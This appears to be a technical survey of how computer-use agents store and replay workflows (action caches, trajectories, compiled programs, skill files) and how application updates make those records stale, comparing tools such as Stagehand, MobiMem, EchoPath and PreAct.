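# Stale Workflow Memories and Cached Action Sequences in Computer-Use Agents After Application Updates

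## What agents store to avoid repeated work, and what an update breaks

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, taps and keystrokes. Many of its tasks recur, such as filing expenses, updating customer records or exporting monthly reports. Developers let agents store a record of what worked so that repeat runs need less effort. This record, called a stored workflow, may be a written procedure, a list of clicks or a whole program, and it describes the software as it was when the record was made. A stored workflow is stale if it no longer fits the software after an update but the agent keeps retrieving it and acting on it.

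### The agent loop and what it costs

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two open-source agents step by step. One of them, Agent S2, begins each cycle by taking a screenshot. A large model reads the screenshot and the history of the run, then writes a plan for the next step ("open the Format menu"). A smaller model turns that plan into screen coordinates, a task called grounding. The agent clicks there, and the large model reads the new screenshot to judge whether the click had the intended effect.

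Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* calls a similar cycle the "agent loop". Anthropic's model can also return a short batch of actions in one response, such as a click followed by typing. Batching reduces the number of model calls, but the model still chooses every action. This is fresh reasoning, meaning that the model reads the current screen and picks each action itself.

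Computer-use agents spend almost all of their time on calls to the large model. On 39 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, planning took 53% of Agent S2's time and reviewing each action took 34%, while taking screenshots and executing clicks took less than 2% each. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate would take a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds.

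Later steps also cost more than early ones, because each prompt includes the history of all previous steps. If the fixed part of the prompt is *b* tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) and each step adds *h* tokens of screenshots and notes, a run of *n* steps sends about *nb* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. Going from 10 steps to 20 roughly quadruples the history part. Abhyankar and colleagues found that steps late in a run could take three times as long as early ones, and that the leading agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the task required.

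Those timings come from 2025 models. Newer models are better but still slower than people. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface components, the fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as the matched human reference.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent procedures, points out that whatever an agent learns while working is lost at the end of its context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once. An agent that has fixed the same fault a hundred times therefore plans the next fix from scratch.

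In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this repeated work an agent can avoid. Over 159 desktop tasks, the median first run used about 572,000 tokens and took 4.5 minutes. On the second run, their system replayed the stored actions on the live application. With one of the models they tried, the median fell to about 20,000 tokens and 127.5 seconds, and 91.2% of the tasks succeeded. The second run used a different screen resolution but the same benchmark environment, so these savings are for software that has not changed. Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for workplaces that control their application versions.

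### Forms of stored workflow

Agents store past runs in forms that differ in how much of the run they keep and in whether a model reads the record or a program executes it.

The loosest form is a *written workflow*, a few lines of text such as "open Billing, choose Invoices, download the latest". Agent Workflow Memory, a method for web agents, stores workflows for a model to consult. The model still reads the live screen and chooses every action, so the text can remain useful after many changes to the application's appearance. It does depend on there being a Billing page with something recognizable as Invoices inside it, and on the steps keeping their order. The drawback is that the model must still run at every step. When Zhao and colleagues gave the model old trajectories to read, using an earlier method called Synapse, the median run used about 586,000 tokens and took about 5.3 minutes,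 saving neither tokens nor time over a first run.

*Cached coordinates and selectors* are at the other end. An action cache stores actions, each with the target on which it worked, so that a program can repeat them without a model call. A target stored as a pixel position depends on the window, screen resolution and layout staying the same. A selector is the address a program uses to find a control, such as a resource identifier or a path through the page structure. It depends on the developer keeping that identifier or structure, which developers have no particular reason to do, since users never see either one. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for phone agents, gives the example of a target whose index in the list of on-screen elements shifts from 23 to 26. Some tools take their targets from the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements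 that the operating system or browser exposes to programs, and can find only what the application puts in that list.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of screens and actions from one run. For each action, EchoPath keeps the screenshots before and after, a cropped image of the target, the timing and the window's position. It also stores the conditions that must hold at the start, the expected effects, and the places where new text can be inserted. Most of these records hold 4 to 13 actions and take up less than a megabyte. Replaying a trajectory depends on more of the software staying the same than using any single selector does, because each screen has to lead to the same next screen as before. If an update adds one page in the middle, every later action runs on the wrong screen.

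*Compiled programs* turn a successful run into code with inputs, loops and branches. PreAct, for example, tests such a program before keeping it. The code depends on the same assumptions as the selectors it contains. It can also fail in situations its branches don't cover, such as when a new pop-up appears.

*Maps of an application's screens* serve many tasks. Each screen is a node in a graph and each action is an edge from one screen to another, so the agent can find a path to the screen it needs. A map is accurate only while the screens and the connections between them stay the same. Rebuilding one can be slow. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports that one system's advance exploration can take up to 100 steps per application at 19.5 seconds a step, or about half an hour. A wrong edge also harms every task whose path crosses it, while a wrong click in a trajectory harms only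 one.

*Skill files* package a procedure for reuse, usually as a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes code. With OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a user performs a job on a Mac while Codex, OpenAI's agent, watches and then drafts a skill. The draft describes when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, the steps in order and how to check the outcome. Codex treats the skill as "reusable context" and works with whatever tools it has, rather than playing back the recorded clicks. OpenAI says the feature works best when "the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear", which assumes that the software will not change the steps. *Record and Replay* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, says the output follows an open standard that agents from several other companies can read, so a stale file can mislead other agents as well as the one that wrote it.

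Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple *S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*). The condition *C* determines whether the skill applies to the current screen and goal, the policy π selects the actions, *T* determines when the skill has finished, and *R* is the interface through which an agent calls it. An update can break π while *C* still returns "yes", because *C* may check for the right application and goal without checking the version. An update can also break *T*. If the skill stops at the first "Done" message and the new version shows that message before the upload finishes, the skill stops early and reports success.

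A stored record can be bad without being stale. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues discuss, curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Those self-generated skills were poor from the start, whereas a stale record was correct when the agent wrote it and later became wrong. Passing an early test is therefore weak evidence that a record still works. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, nevertheless finds that developers treat many skill libraries as static, writing them once and rarely issuing a new version.

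### What an update changes

Release notes sort updates into features and fixes. For a stored workflow it is more useful to sort them by which assumption they break.

An update may change a control's identifier or position. The Save button may look the same but move from the toolbar into a menu, or get a new internal name when the page is rebuilt. An update may also change a label, so that "Submit" becomes "Send for approval", or change the order or number of steps by adding a confirmation page or merging two forms into one. It may also change the effect or default of a control that looks the same. For example, "Save" may now publish the document to the whole team, or the export dialog may default to the last 30 days instead of the last calendar month.

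| What the update changes | Records it tends to break | Records it tends to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier or position of a control | Coordinates, selectors, programs built on either | Written workflows, skill files in plain prose |
| Label of a control | Selectors that match text, instructions that quote the label | Coordinates, selectors that use an identifier |
| Order or number of steps | Trajectories, programs, screen maps, numbered instructions | Single cached actions on screens that remain |
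| Effect or default behind an unchanged look | All forms | None |

These categories overlap somewhat. A model that reads "press Submit" and sees only "Send for approval" will often match the two, but a text-matching selector will not. A single redesign can also make all of these changes at once.

The last row matters most for safety. Moved buttons and new pages are visible, so a system can in principle detect them by comparing the screen with the one it recorded. When an update changes only what a button does, the screen looks the same at the moment of the click. The instruction "press Save" and the stored image still match the button, and the selector still finds it, but clicking it now does the wrong thing.

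### How often applications change

Bai and colleagues justify their concern about updates with two sources on release frequency, whose figures differ widely. The more recent is *App Update Frequency Statistics 2026* (2026) from 42matters, a company that sells app store data. It reports that, of the 1,000 Google Play apps with the most ratings, 398 are updated at least weekly, 756 at least monthly and 964 at least yearly.

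In the older source, the peer-reviewed *Fresh apps* (2015), McIlroy, Ali and Hassan checked 10,713 popular free apps on Google Play every day for 47 days in early 2014. Developers updated 34% of the apps at least once, 14% at least every two weeks, and only 0.9% at least weekly. This count is twelve years older than the one from 42matters and uses a broader sample. It covers the top 400 apps in each of 30 store categories, including comics and medical apps, whereas 42matters counts only the biggest apps. Many apps outside both samples are rarely updated. Appfigures' *Opportunity Time* (2023) found that 34% of all apps across Google's and Apple's stores had gone more than two years without an update. An agent working in a leading shopping or messaging app will probably encounter a new version every week or month, while one operating a neglected niche tool may see none for years.

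Most releases probably don't break any given workflow, so release counts overstate the damage. When the developers of the 100 most frequently updated apps in the 2014 sample gave a reason for a release, it was a bug fix 63% of the time and a new feature 35% of the time. But small risks accumulate. If each release has an independent chance *p* of breaking a particular stored workflow, the workflow survives *n* releases with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an illustrative *p* of 2%, a workflow has a 78% chance of lasting a year in an app with monthly releases, and about 35% in an app with weekly releases. The real value of *p* can't be determined from release counts, and must also depend on how many screens the workflow touches.

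An agent also cannot rely on the vendor to announce what changed. McIlroy and colleagues found that 45% of the updates to those 100 apps came with no information about their content, and that the code in these updates had changed about as much as in the others.

Two versions of an application can be live at once. In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens that share over days or weeks. In an A/B test, the developer compares two designs by showing each to a different group of users. A workflow that one employee's agent recorded on Monday may therefore fail for a colleague's agent the same afternoon. If the system then repairs the shared record for the colleague, the record stops working for the first employee. The failures look random to an operator, who may be tempted simply to retry.

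A version number does not always show whether an application has changed. On Google Play, a developer can attach several packages to one app for different device models, and McIlroy and colleagues saw update dates change while the version number and the package on their simulated phone stayed the same. The problem is worse for web applications, because the server can change a page between two visits without the user installing anything.

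Researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of change. *TransBench* (2025) covers 15 categories of app and includes pages from successive versions, to measure whether agents still find the right control after an update. Such tests are rare, and Bai and colleagues, who cite *TransBench*, did not vary the app version in their own experiments.

### Three results of a stale step

When a system executes a step that no longer fits the software, one of three things happens.

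The step may *fail visibly*. Suppose an agent files expenses by pressing a button with the identifier `submit-btn`, and the update changes that identifier. The selector matches nothing, the program raises an error, and the run stops. This is a cache miss, meaning that no stored step can be used. The system then usually resorts to fallback, which hands control back to fresh reasoning. The expense still gets filed, but the task takes more time and tokens.

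The step may *hit the wrong target*. An agent archives an email by opening a menu and clicking the third entry, Archive. The update adds an entry at the top of the menu, so the third entry is now Delete, and the click deletes the email without an error. The harm depends on whether the application can undo the deletion and whether the next screen shows the mistake.

The step may also *fail silently*, meaning that the run reports success although the task was not done, or was done to the wrong item. For example, an agent might export last month's sales on the first of every month, and an update might change the export dialog's default to the last 30 days. Every click still lands on the intended control, a file with the usual name arrives in the usual folder, and the run reports success, but the file contains the wrong figures. The mailbox run is also a silent failure if it reports success and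 nobody checks the trash.

The form of the record influences which of these results is likely. A missing identifier tends to stop a program at once, so its brittleness, normally a drawback, is useful in this respect. A coordinate almost never stops the program, because there is always some pixel at that position to click. Selectors that count, such as "the third item in the list", also keep resolving after the list has changed.

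Unlike a visible failure, which marks the record as suspect, a silent failure is logged as another success. A system that ranks its stored workflows by past success then becomes more likely to retrieve the stale one. To keep such runs out of its store, EchoPath saves a run only if an external evaluator confirms the finished file or output. Benchmarks come with such evaluators, but an office that exports a sales report every month usually has none.

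## The case for replaying stored actions and calling the model only on failure

The cheapest way to reuse a stored workflow is to replay its steps and call the model only when one fails. Supporters of this approach argue that little changes between runs of the same task. Browserbase, which develops the browser-automation tool Stagehand and so has a product to sell, describes companies that repeatedly process invoices through the same vendor portals. The invoices differ, but the login page, the form and the submit button stay the same. An agent that reasons afresh has to work out the form's layout on every visit, which adds to the cost of each run.

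A ten-step workflow that runs once a day, with one model call per step, needs 300 calls in a 30-day month if the agent reasons afresh on every run. If the system replays stored actions instead, and an update breaks one step halfway through the month, it needs 11 calls, ten on the first day and one to find the new control on the day of the break. After the first run, the number of calls under replay grows with the number of changes rather than the number of runs. This reduction depends on steps rarely changing between runs and on changed steps failing in a way that the system can detect.

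There is some evidence that most runs of a workflow take place on an unchanged site. Browserbase describes a company with a team dedicated to repairing automation scripts for more than 650 vendor websites, where scripts break every two to three weeks. Browserbase uses this example to argue against ordinary scripts, but it also supports replay. Even if every script broke that often, a daily workflow would run on an unchanged site 13 times out of 14, or 20 out of 21. The company needs a repair team because its scripts can't call a model when they break.

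The second assumption is weaker. An update that changes only what a button does raises no error, so a system that calls the model only after an error will keep replaying the stored actions.

Replay is also more predictable, because it takes the same route to a button each time, while a model may choose a slightly different one. Many of the businesses that buy computer-use agents already run robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows a fixed script. The startup Pig.dev built agents for old Windows applications in healthcare and lending. In a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, its founders wrote that the agents were slow, expensive and unpredictable compared with RPA, and that customers "just want AI to handle the edge cases".

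Browserbase reports that caching cut one payment-portal automation from 2 minutes 20 seconds to 30 seconds, and a customer-record lookup from 41 seconds to under 5. It also says that taking 80% of actions from the cache cuts the model bill by 80%, but this is true only if the other 20% cost no more than an average action. Browserbase makes the product and does not explain how it arrived at these figures.

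### How an action cache works in a browser

A developer using Stagehand writes an instruction in plain English, such as "click the submit button". The first time the instruction runs, a model reads the page, picks an element and clicks it. Stagehand then saves the result under a cache key, a label computed from the circumstances of the request, so it can find the result again.

According to Stagehand's documentation, which quotes the tool's source code, the key for a single action is a hash of the exact instruction text, the page address, and the names of any variables. The saved entry is a small text file containing those three items, a description of the action, and the action itself with its selector. On the next request, Stagehand computes the key again and, if it finds an entry, runs the saved action without a model call.

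Stagehand's cache key includes variable names but not their values, so a developer can write "type %email% into the email field" and one entry serves every customer. Browserbase illustrates the benefit with a company that automates visa applications. The company had built its own cache and keyed it on the full prompt, which included the applicant's name, so every new applicant caused a cache miss and a form could take ten minutes to fill in.

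A miss occurs when the key differs in any way. "Press the submit button" misses an entry saved under "click the submit button", and a page that moves from `/login` to `/signin` misses too. Stagehand can also cache a whole multi-step task under a key that includes the model, the tools and the system prompt. Changing the model therefore discards the stored workflow, but redesigning the website at the same address does not, because neither key describes the page's content. After an ordinary update the old entry is still a hit, and the problem appears only when Stagehand tries to act.

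Stagehand waits briefly, in case the element is still loading, and tries the saved action. In the documentation's example, the site's developers have removed the identifier `submit` from a button and given it the style class `btn-primary`, so the old selector matches nothing and the wait runs out. Stagehand then sends the instruction, "click the submit button", to the model again. The model reads the new page and returns a new selector, which Stagehand uses to click the button. Because the click succeeded with a different selector, Stagehand updates the saved entry, and the next run needs no model call.

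This repair is possible because the saved instruction describes which button the developer wanted, whereas a selector alone records only where the button was. The repair still depends on how well the instruction is written. "Click the second button," for example, gives the model little help once the buttons have moved.

The Stagehand developers list "wrong element" among the failures that start a repair, but the code they quote only waits for the selector to match something and then acts. Momentic, which has a similar cache for its own browser agents, admits that at first its cache did not check whether the element matched the user's intent, so a replay could act on the wrong target without any error.

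Browserbase describes a stricter key for its hosted version of the cache. That version compares pages by their address and by a structural snapshot of their contents, including embedded frames, so a changed layout causes a miss before any click. It also strips tracking codes from addresses, since these cause needless misses. A stricter comparison could send the system back to the model more often for harmless changes, such as a new banner. Browserbase does not say how large a difference the snapshot tolerates.

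According to the Stagehand documentation, an action takes one to three seconds with a model call and 150 to 300 milliseconds from the cache. The documentation claims a speed-up of 10 to 20 times, but these timings give about 7 times at the low ends of the ranges and 10 times at the high ends.

HyperAgent, a similar tool from Hyperbrowser, leaves more of the work to the developer. According to Hyperbrowser's documentation, every task returns a recording, which the developer saves and later passes back for replay, so there is no key to look up. Each step in the recording holds an instruction, a method (such as click or fill), any text to enter, and an XPath, a selector that gives the element's path through the page's structure. On replay, HyperAgent tries the XPath first and retries it up to a limit the developer sets (three in Hyperbrowser's examples). If the XPath still fails, the model looks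 for the element using the saved instruction. If that also fails, the run stops by default.

Hyperbrowser shows a log of one such fallback, from a flight search. The instruction was "Select the LATAM/Delta flight with the lowest carbon emissions", and the saved XPath ran through `li[5]`, the fifth item in the results list. The XPath failed, so the model was called, found the right flight at `li[4]`, and the step completed. The cause is not in the log. Flight results often change order, so the target may well have moved without any software update. If the XPath had still matched a fifth item, the replay would have clicked it without calling the model.

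HyperAgent also differs from Stagehand in that Hyperbrowser describes no automatic rewrite of the recording. It tells users who see frequent fallback warnings to run the original task again and replace the old recording with the new one. Until someone does that, every run repeats the failed attempts and incurs the cost of the model call.

### Muscle-Mem and Workflow-Use

Muscle-Mem, which Pig.dev released in May 2025, works below the level of the browser. It records an agent's tool calls (click, type, look up an order) and replays the sequence when the same task returns. In the *Show HN* launch post, edunteman (2025) compared it to a just-in-time compiler, which turns frequently used code into a faster form while the code runs.

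Muscle-Mem leaves it to the developer to decide whether a replay is safe, by attaching a check made of two functions to each tool. When the agent first runs the tool, `capture` saves whatever facts about the environment the developer considers relevant. Before a replay, `compare` checks them against the current ones. The sample code in Pig.dev's *Muscle Mem* captures only the time and accepts a stored call if it is less than a second old. The second run is a cache hit, and the third, after a three-second pause, is a miss. For a refund tool, according to Starlog's article on the library, `capture` might look up the order and save its state. For a screen, it might save an image of the area around the button.

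This design can express almost any check, including checks on data that no selector reveals. But Muscle-Mem protects against an update only if the developer foresaw what the update might change. For example, a `compare` function that checks only the order's status will still pass after the refund page is redesigned.

Workflow-Use comes from the makers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent. A person demonstrates a task in the browser, and the tool turns the demonstration into a fixed workflow with variables. SourcePulse's *workflow-use by browser-use* describes the workflow as an executable file in JSON, a structured text format. According to the project's description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the workflow falls back to the Browser Use agent "if a step fails". Because only a failure triggers the fallback, the agent does not check steps that run without an error. Researchers have since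 measured the costs of both tools alongside those of PreAct.

### MobiMem: matching the target before each action

The browser tools detect a change by trying the old step. MobiMem, a phone-agent system that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Training*, looks for the target before it acts. It has separate memories for the user's preferences, task templates for the model to follow, and actions to replay. The action memory has two structures because tasks can overlap in two ways.

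The first structure, ActTree, is a tree in which each node is a screen and each branch is an action that leads to another screen. Tasks in the same app tend to start with the same steps. For example, searching for milk and searching for batteries both begin with opening the shop and tapping the search box. ActTree stores these shared steps once. When a new task arrives, MobiMem has to determine how much of the stored path it can reuse. *MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this works in an earlier system from the same institute. Each branch has a list of the past tasks that used it. At each level of the tree, a small model computes how similar the new task's description is to those of the past tasks, and a second small model scores the closest candidates. If one of them passes a threshold, the system replays the action. Otherwise, the large model takes over.

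ActTree must stop reusing actions where tasks diverge, because the later screens may differ. ActChain, the second structure, can reuse actions after that point by using a template that separates fixed steps from steps that depend on a value. In a hotel booking, opening the search form and pressing Search are fixed steps, while entering the city depends on the task. MobiMem replays the fixed steps, including those after the city, and calls the model to enter a city it has not handled before. If an earlier task used the same city, MobiMem replays that step too.

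Before every replayed action, MobiMem searches the phone's list of on-screen elements for one whose resource identifier, class (the type of control) and text match the recorded target, allowing small differences. If no element matches, MobiMem treats the page as changed by an update or by changing content. In what Liu and colleagues call a rollback, it then discards the cached action, hands the remaining steps to the model, and records what the model does. The rollback doesn't need to undo anything in the app, because the check comes before the tap.

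The new recording either replaces the stale entry or joins the tree as an alternative path. Keeping both paths should help during a staged rollout, though Liu and colleagues do not test that case.

MobiAgent instead used a small vision model to check whether the content inside the target's old bounding box had changed, so it invalidated the cached action when a button moved. MobiMem finds the same button in its new place and reuses the action. It can therefore handle rearranged screens, but it depends on the app's developers keeping their identifiers and labels. Both checks look at the target, so a button with the same identifier, class and label passes MobiMem's test even if an update has changed what it does.

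Liu and colleagues measured reuse on 454 tasks from eight categories, including email, train tickets, food delivery and hotels. A language model generated the variations within each category. ActTree reused 37.5% of actions on average. ActChain reused 59.7% with templates that a language model wrote and 77.3% with templates that people wrote. People kept fixed and variable actions in separate steps, while the language model often mixed them, which forces a new model call for the whole step. Reuse was more than 92% for hotel queries and train tickets, and about 70% for shopping and web browsing.

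These rates depend heavily on how repetitive the workload is. Zhang and colleagues found a replay rate of 30–60% when simulated users spread their requests evenly, and 60–85% when 80% of requests fell on 20% of the tasks, a pattern they consider closer to real habits. They report that more than 99% of the replayed actions were correct. Liu and colleagues report reuse and time for their replayed runs but give no success rate.

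The headline result is a reduction in latency of up to nine times, and it comes from one setting: a phone that ran the model on its own processor, where a task took 153.2 seconds on average without the cache. On that phone the gains ranged from 1.6 to 9 times depending on the task. With the model on a data-center graphics card, average times fell less:

| Model, running on a server | Without action memory | With action memory | Average speed-up |
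|---|---|---|---|
| MobiMind-4B | 14.1 s | 8.6 s | 1.6 times |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 14.7 s | 8.8 s | 1.7 times |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 38.0 s | 16.2 s | 2.3 times |

All of these runs used the human-written templates. The savings on the server are modest because a small model needs little time there. If replay saves exactly the model time of each reused action, a saving of 5.5 seconds at 77.3% reuse implies about 7 seconds of model time in MobiMind's 14.1-second run. The other half went to the app and the phone, which no cache can speed up. Replay saves the most time when the model is slow, which is truer of the large models in the desktop tests of Abhyankar and colleagues than of these small ones.

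Liu and colleagues give app updates as a reason for the check and the rollback, but they mention no app update in their tests. Their cache misses came from tasks with new values and from content that changes from day to day. The 77.3% reuse rate is therefore for software that, as far as they report, stayed the same. They did not measure how often the check would catch a real update or how often fuzzy matching would let a wrong element through.

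### EchoPath: stored runs as callable procedures

EchoPath, a desktop system by Zhao and colleagues, packages a successful run as a procedure that an agent can call like a software tool. A procedure for updating a client record, for example, has a name, conditions under which it may run, and blanks for the values that change. A model may alter only the blanks. Clicks, shortcuts and save commands stay fixed, and EchoPath rejects the procedure if a task needs any of them to change. In an offline test on 50 procedures, it accepted all 50 permitted substitutions and refused all 50 forbidden ones.

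Before replaying a procedure, EchoPath compares the wording of the new request with the stored intents and applies pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the application is the right one and whether an evaluator confirmed the original run. No test checks the application's version number. EchoPath found the correct procedure every time, even after Zhao and colleagues added 500 distractors to the library of 159.

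For each click, EchoPath compares its stored picture of the target with every position in the current screenshot, at sizes from half to double the original. It accepts the best match only if that match scores at least 0.78 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.02. The second condition prevents it from guessing between near-identical icons, which are common on screens. If either condition fails, EchoPath stops before it clicks. In a test on 200 recorded clicks with randomly rescaled screenshots, it accepted a match in 95% of cases, and every accepted position was within 10 pixels of the correct one. The pictures and screenshots came from the same recordings, so the test covers resizing but not redesign.

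EchoPath has two kinds of fallback, so a small problem doesn't force a full restart. If one target is missing but the rest of the situation fits, a model uses the screenshot and the stored picture to locate the target or close a pop-up covering it, and replay then continues. If the wrong application is open, a required document is absent, or a click led to an unexpected screen, the model takes over the task, sometimes with the old procedure as a reference.

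The test of the starting screen was less reliable. It accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain these errors. They took the unsuitable screens from a different application wherever they could. An updated version of the same application will usually look more like the recorded one than a different application does, so this test is unlikely to stop many stale replays on its own.

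On the second pass through the 159 tasks, the success rate was 91.2% with GPT-5.5, 92.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.3% with Kimi K3. With GPT-5.5, 14 tasks that had succeeded once failed the second time, even though the software was the same. Synapse, which gives the model old runs to read, reached 91.8%, so replay was almost as reliable as reasoning afresh.

When a procedure stops working, EchoPath can also quarantine it, fork a repaired copy, or retire it while keeping its history. Zhao and colleagues do not test these options on a new version of an application, and they list rearranged toolbars and translated interfaces among the changes that their image matching handles poorly.

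### What makers tell users about re-recording

Stagehand, MobiMem and EchoPath can all save a repair automatically after a fallback, but their makers expect some updates to be too large for that. The Stagehand documentation advises developers to delete the cache after redesigning their site, and suggests putting the application's version number in the cache folder's name so that each new version starts with an empty cache. This is sound advice for a company that automates its own website, but one that automates a supplier's portal usually has no version number to use and no notice of a redesign. Hyperbrowser warns that users may have to re-record frequently if a page's layout changes often.

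OpenAI's documentation for Record & Replay gives less guidance, although the feature starts from a recording. The guide explains how to make a good demonstration and refine the resulting skill, for example by adding naming conventions or default values, but it has no instructions for re-recording after an application changes. Because Codex chooses its own actions, a moved button is less of a problem than it would be for a replayed click. If an update changes the procedure itself, the user has to notice and record it again.

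## The case for checking every screen and testing a program before keeping it

Tools such as Stagehand and Workflow-Use call the model when a step fails, but many stale steps don't fail. A click can land on the right button and have no effect, or a field can clear itself after the agent types into it, and the replay still continues to the end. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) starts from this weakness. A recording lists the actions of one successful run but not the result each action should produce, so a system replaying it has nothing to compare the screen with.

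Reuse makes the problem worse. An agent that reasons afresh and fails to save a contact on Monday may well succeed on Tuesday, but a faulty stored program repeats its error on every run. If the program reports success each time, a daily task can fail 30 times in a month before anyone checks. Li therefore wants verification before each action and again before a new program is stored.

Li built PreAct on this principle at Pine AI as a layer around an existing agent. On phones it uses T3A, an agent from the AndroidWorld benchmark, and on desktops and websites it uses Anthropic's computer-use interface. After the agent succeeds at a task, PreAct turns the run into a program that it can replay without calling a model at each step.

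### The "add a contact" program

Li reproduces one complete program from PreAct's store. The agent had completed an AndroidWorld task to create a contact named Emilia Gonzalez with a given phone number. A model then compiled the record of that run into a state machine, a graph in which each state is a stage of the task and each transition is an action that leads to another state. Every state except the last has a check, which passes if a particular element appears in the phone's accessibility tree within two to five seconds.

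| State | What the check looks for | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | The floating button for creating a contact | Tap that button |
| New-contact form open | A text field with the hint "First name" | Type the first name there |
| First name entered | A text field with the hint "Last name" | Type the last name there |
| Last name entered | A text field with the hint "Phone" | Type the number there |
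| Phone number entered | The phone-type option "Mobile" | Tap it |
| Phone type selected | The Save button in the toolbar | Tap it |
| Contact saved | No element (this state marks the end) | None |

The compiler replaced the values the agent had typed with the parameters `first_name`, `last_name` and `phone_number`. When a user asks for a different contact, PreAct fills in the new values and runs the same graph.

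Li writes a program as *P* = (*S*, *T*, *M*, *V*). *S* is the set of states, each with a name, a description and a check. *T* is the set of transitions (*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>j</sub>, *a*), in which action *a* leads from *s*<sub>i</sub> to *s*<sub>j</sub>. *M* holds the task description, the application, the parameters and a signature that identifies the family of tasks the program serves. *V* specifies which values PreAct reads off the screen when the task is to answer a question.

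A graph can handle application changes better than a list of actions because one state can have several outgoing transitions. Li's example is a delete confirmation dialog that appears only in some versions of an app. A program with a branch for the dialog works whether or not it appears, which would help during a staged rollout.

The printed program checks less than the idea behind it suggests. Li describes checking that the name field contains the text just typed, but each check in the program only looks for the control that the next action will use. The "first name entered" state therefore passes as soon as a last-name field exists, and on a form that shows all its fields at once, that field exists before any typing. A tool that tried each selector in turn with no checks would stop at nearly the same places. The program would detect an update that relabels a field or puts a new page before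 the form. It would miss an update that changes what Save does or adds a confirmation page after Save, because the last state doesn't check for anything.

### PreAct's loop and its storage test

PreAct handles each request in the same order:

1. A selector compares the request with the stored programs and returns one program or none. By default the selector is a model that reads the programs' descriptions and parameters.
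2. If the selector returns a program, PreAct walks through its graph, waiting for each state's check to pass before it performs the next action. The replay counts only if it succeeds and covers more than half of the program.
3. If no program fits, a check fails or an action raises an error, the full agent takes over. After a partial replay, it continues from the current screen.
4. If the agent completes the task, a model compiles the record of the run into a new program.
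5. PreAct resets the environment to the task's starting point and replays the new program there.
6. If the program passes this test, PreAct stores it, replacing any program that has the same signature.

A program passes the test if its replay reaches the final state without an error and an independent evaluator confirms that the task is done. In Li's experiments, the evaluator was the benchmark's scoring code.

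Each condition catches faults that the other would miss. With the evaluator alone, PreAct could store a program whose actions did nothing, because the environment may still hold the correct result from an earlier step. If it relied only on a clean replay, it could store a program that performs every action but leaves the task undone. In Li's example of this, a program fills in the contact form and taps Save, but a stale field has left the name blank, so the phone saves no contact.

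Faults of this kind often arise when the model writes the program. In an audit of 58 Android programs, Li classed 16 as risky because they lacked a step back to the previous screen in tasks that edit, move or delete something. All seven web programs in the audit read page content that can change between runs. On a set of questions about a shop's admin website, the storage test rejected about 83% of newly compiled programs. Repeated runs went better with the storage test than without it on all three of Li's benchmarks.

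Zhao and colleagues chose a lighter storage rule for EchoPath, requiring an evaluator to approve the original run. This rule is more reasonable for EchoPath than it would be for PreAct, because EchoPath keeps the recorded actions largely unchanged, while PreAct has a model rewrite the run as a program.

Li found choosing a program easier than expected, at least for familiar tasks. A model reworded the requests for 15 stored phone programs into 45 new requests. The model-based selector found a suitable program for 75.6% of them and returned nothing for the rest, which only means running those tasks from scratch. A simpler retriever based on text similarity found a suitable program every time after Li tuned its threshold.

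The method did worse on unfamiliar tasks. With a store built from six desktop tasks, the selector chose an unsuitable program for about 6 of 30 new tasks. For one email task it picked a program for clearing browser history, because both descriptions involved cleaning something up. The checks correctly failed on the wrong page, but the attempts used up time that the agent needed. The success rate averaged 55.6%, compared with about 67% without the store. Li treats the gap as only indicative because the agent made just one pass without the store.

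The test before storage checks a program only against the application as it was that day. In PreAct's published algorithm, a successful replay ends the task without consulting the evaluator, so after an update only the checks on each screen protect the user. PreAct compiles a replacement only if a replay fails. Li compared first and second passes over the same benchmark tasks and mentions no application update between them.

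Replacing a program could also hurt users of another live version, just as repairing a shared record can during a staged rollout. Li describes programs gaining branches as they encounter new dialogs, but the published algorithm can only insert or replace programs.

### Preconditions and postconditions in Agent JIT Compilation

Each PreAct program serves one family of tasks. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores smaller tools, such as `list_restaurants` and `add_to_cart`, and attaches conditions to them. An agent can combine these tools for tasks it has not done before. A model writes the code for each tool from records of earlier runs. For each new request, a model writes a plan, also in code, that calls the tools.

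Each tool's definition includes a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. For a tool that adds a dish to the cart, the precondition might be that a menu page is open and the postcondition that the dish is in the cart. The definition also gives the types of the tool's inputs and outputs, and may include code that tests either condition on the live page.

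The system checks a plan before the browser does anything. It follows the plan's code and keeps a set *s* of the conditions established so far. For each tool *t*, it requires that *pre*(*t*) ⊆ *s* and then adds *post*(*t*) to *s*. If a precondition is missing, it rejects the plan and returns the error to the model for another attempt. The model can make several attempts in parallel, and the system picks the valid plan with the lowest estimated cost. The estimate multiplies a call's cost by 10 for each loop around it, which favors plans that avoid calling a model repeatedly.

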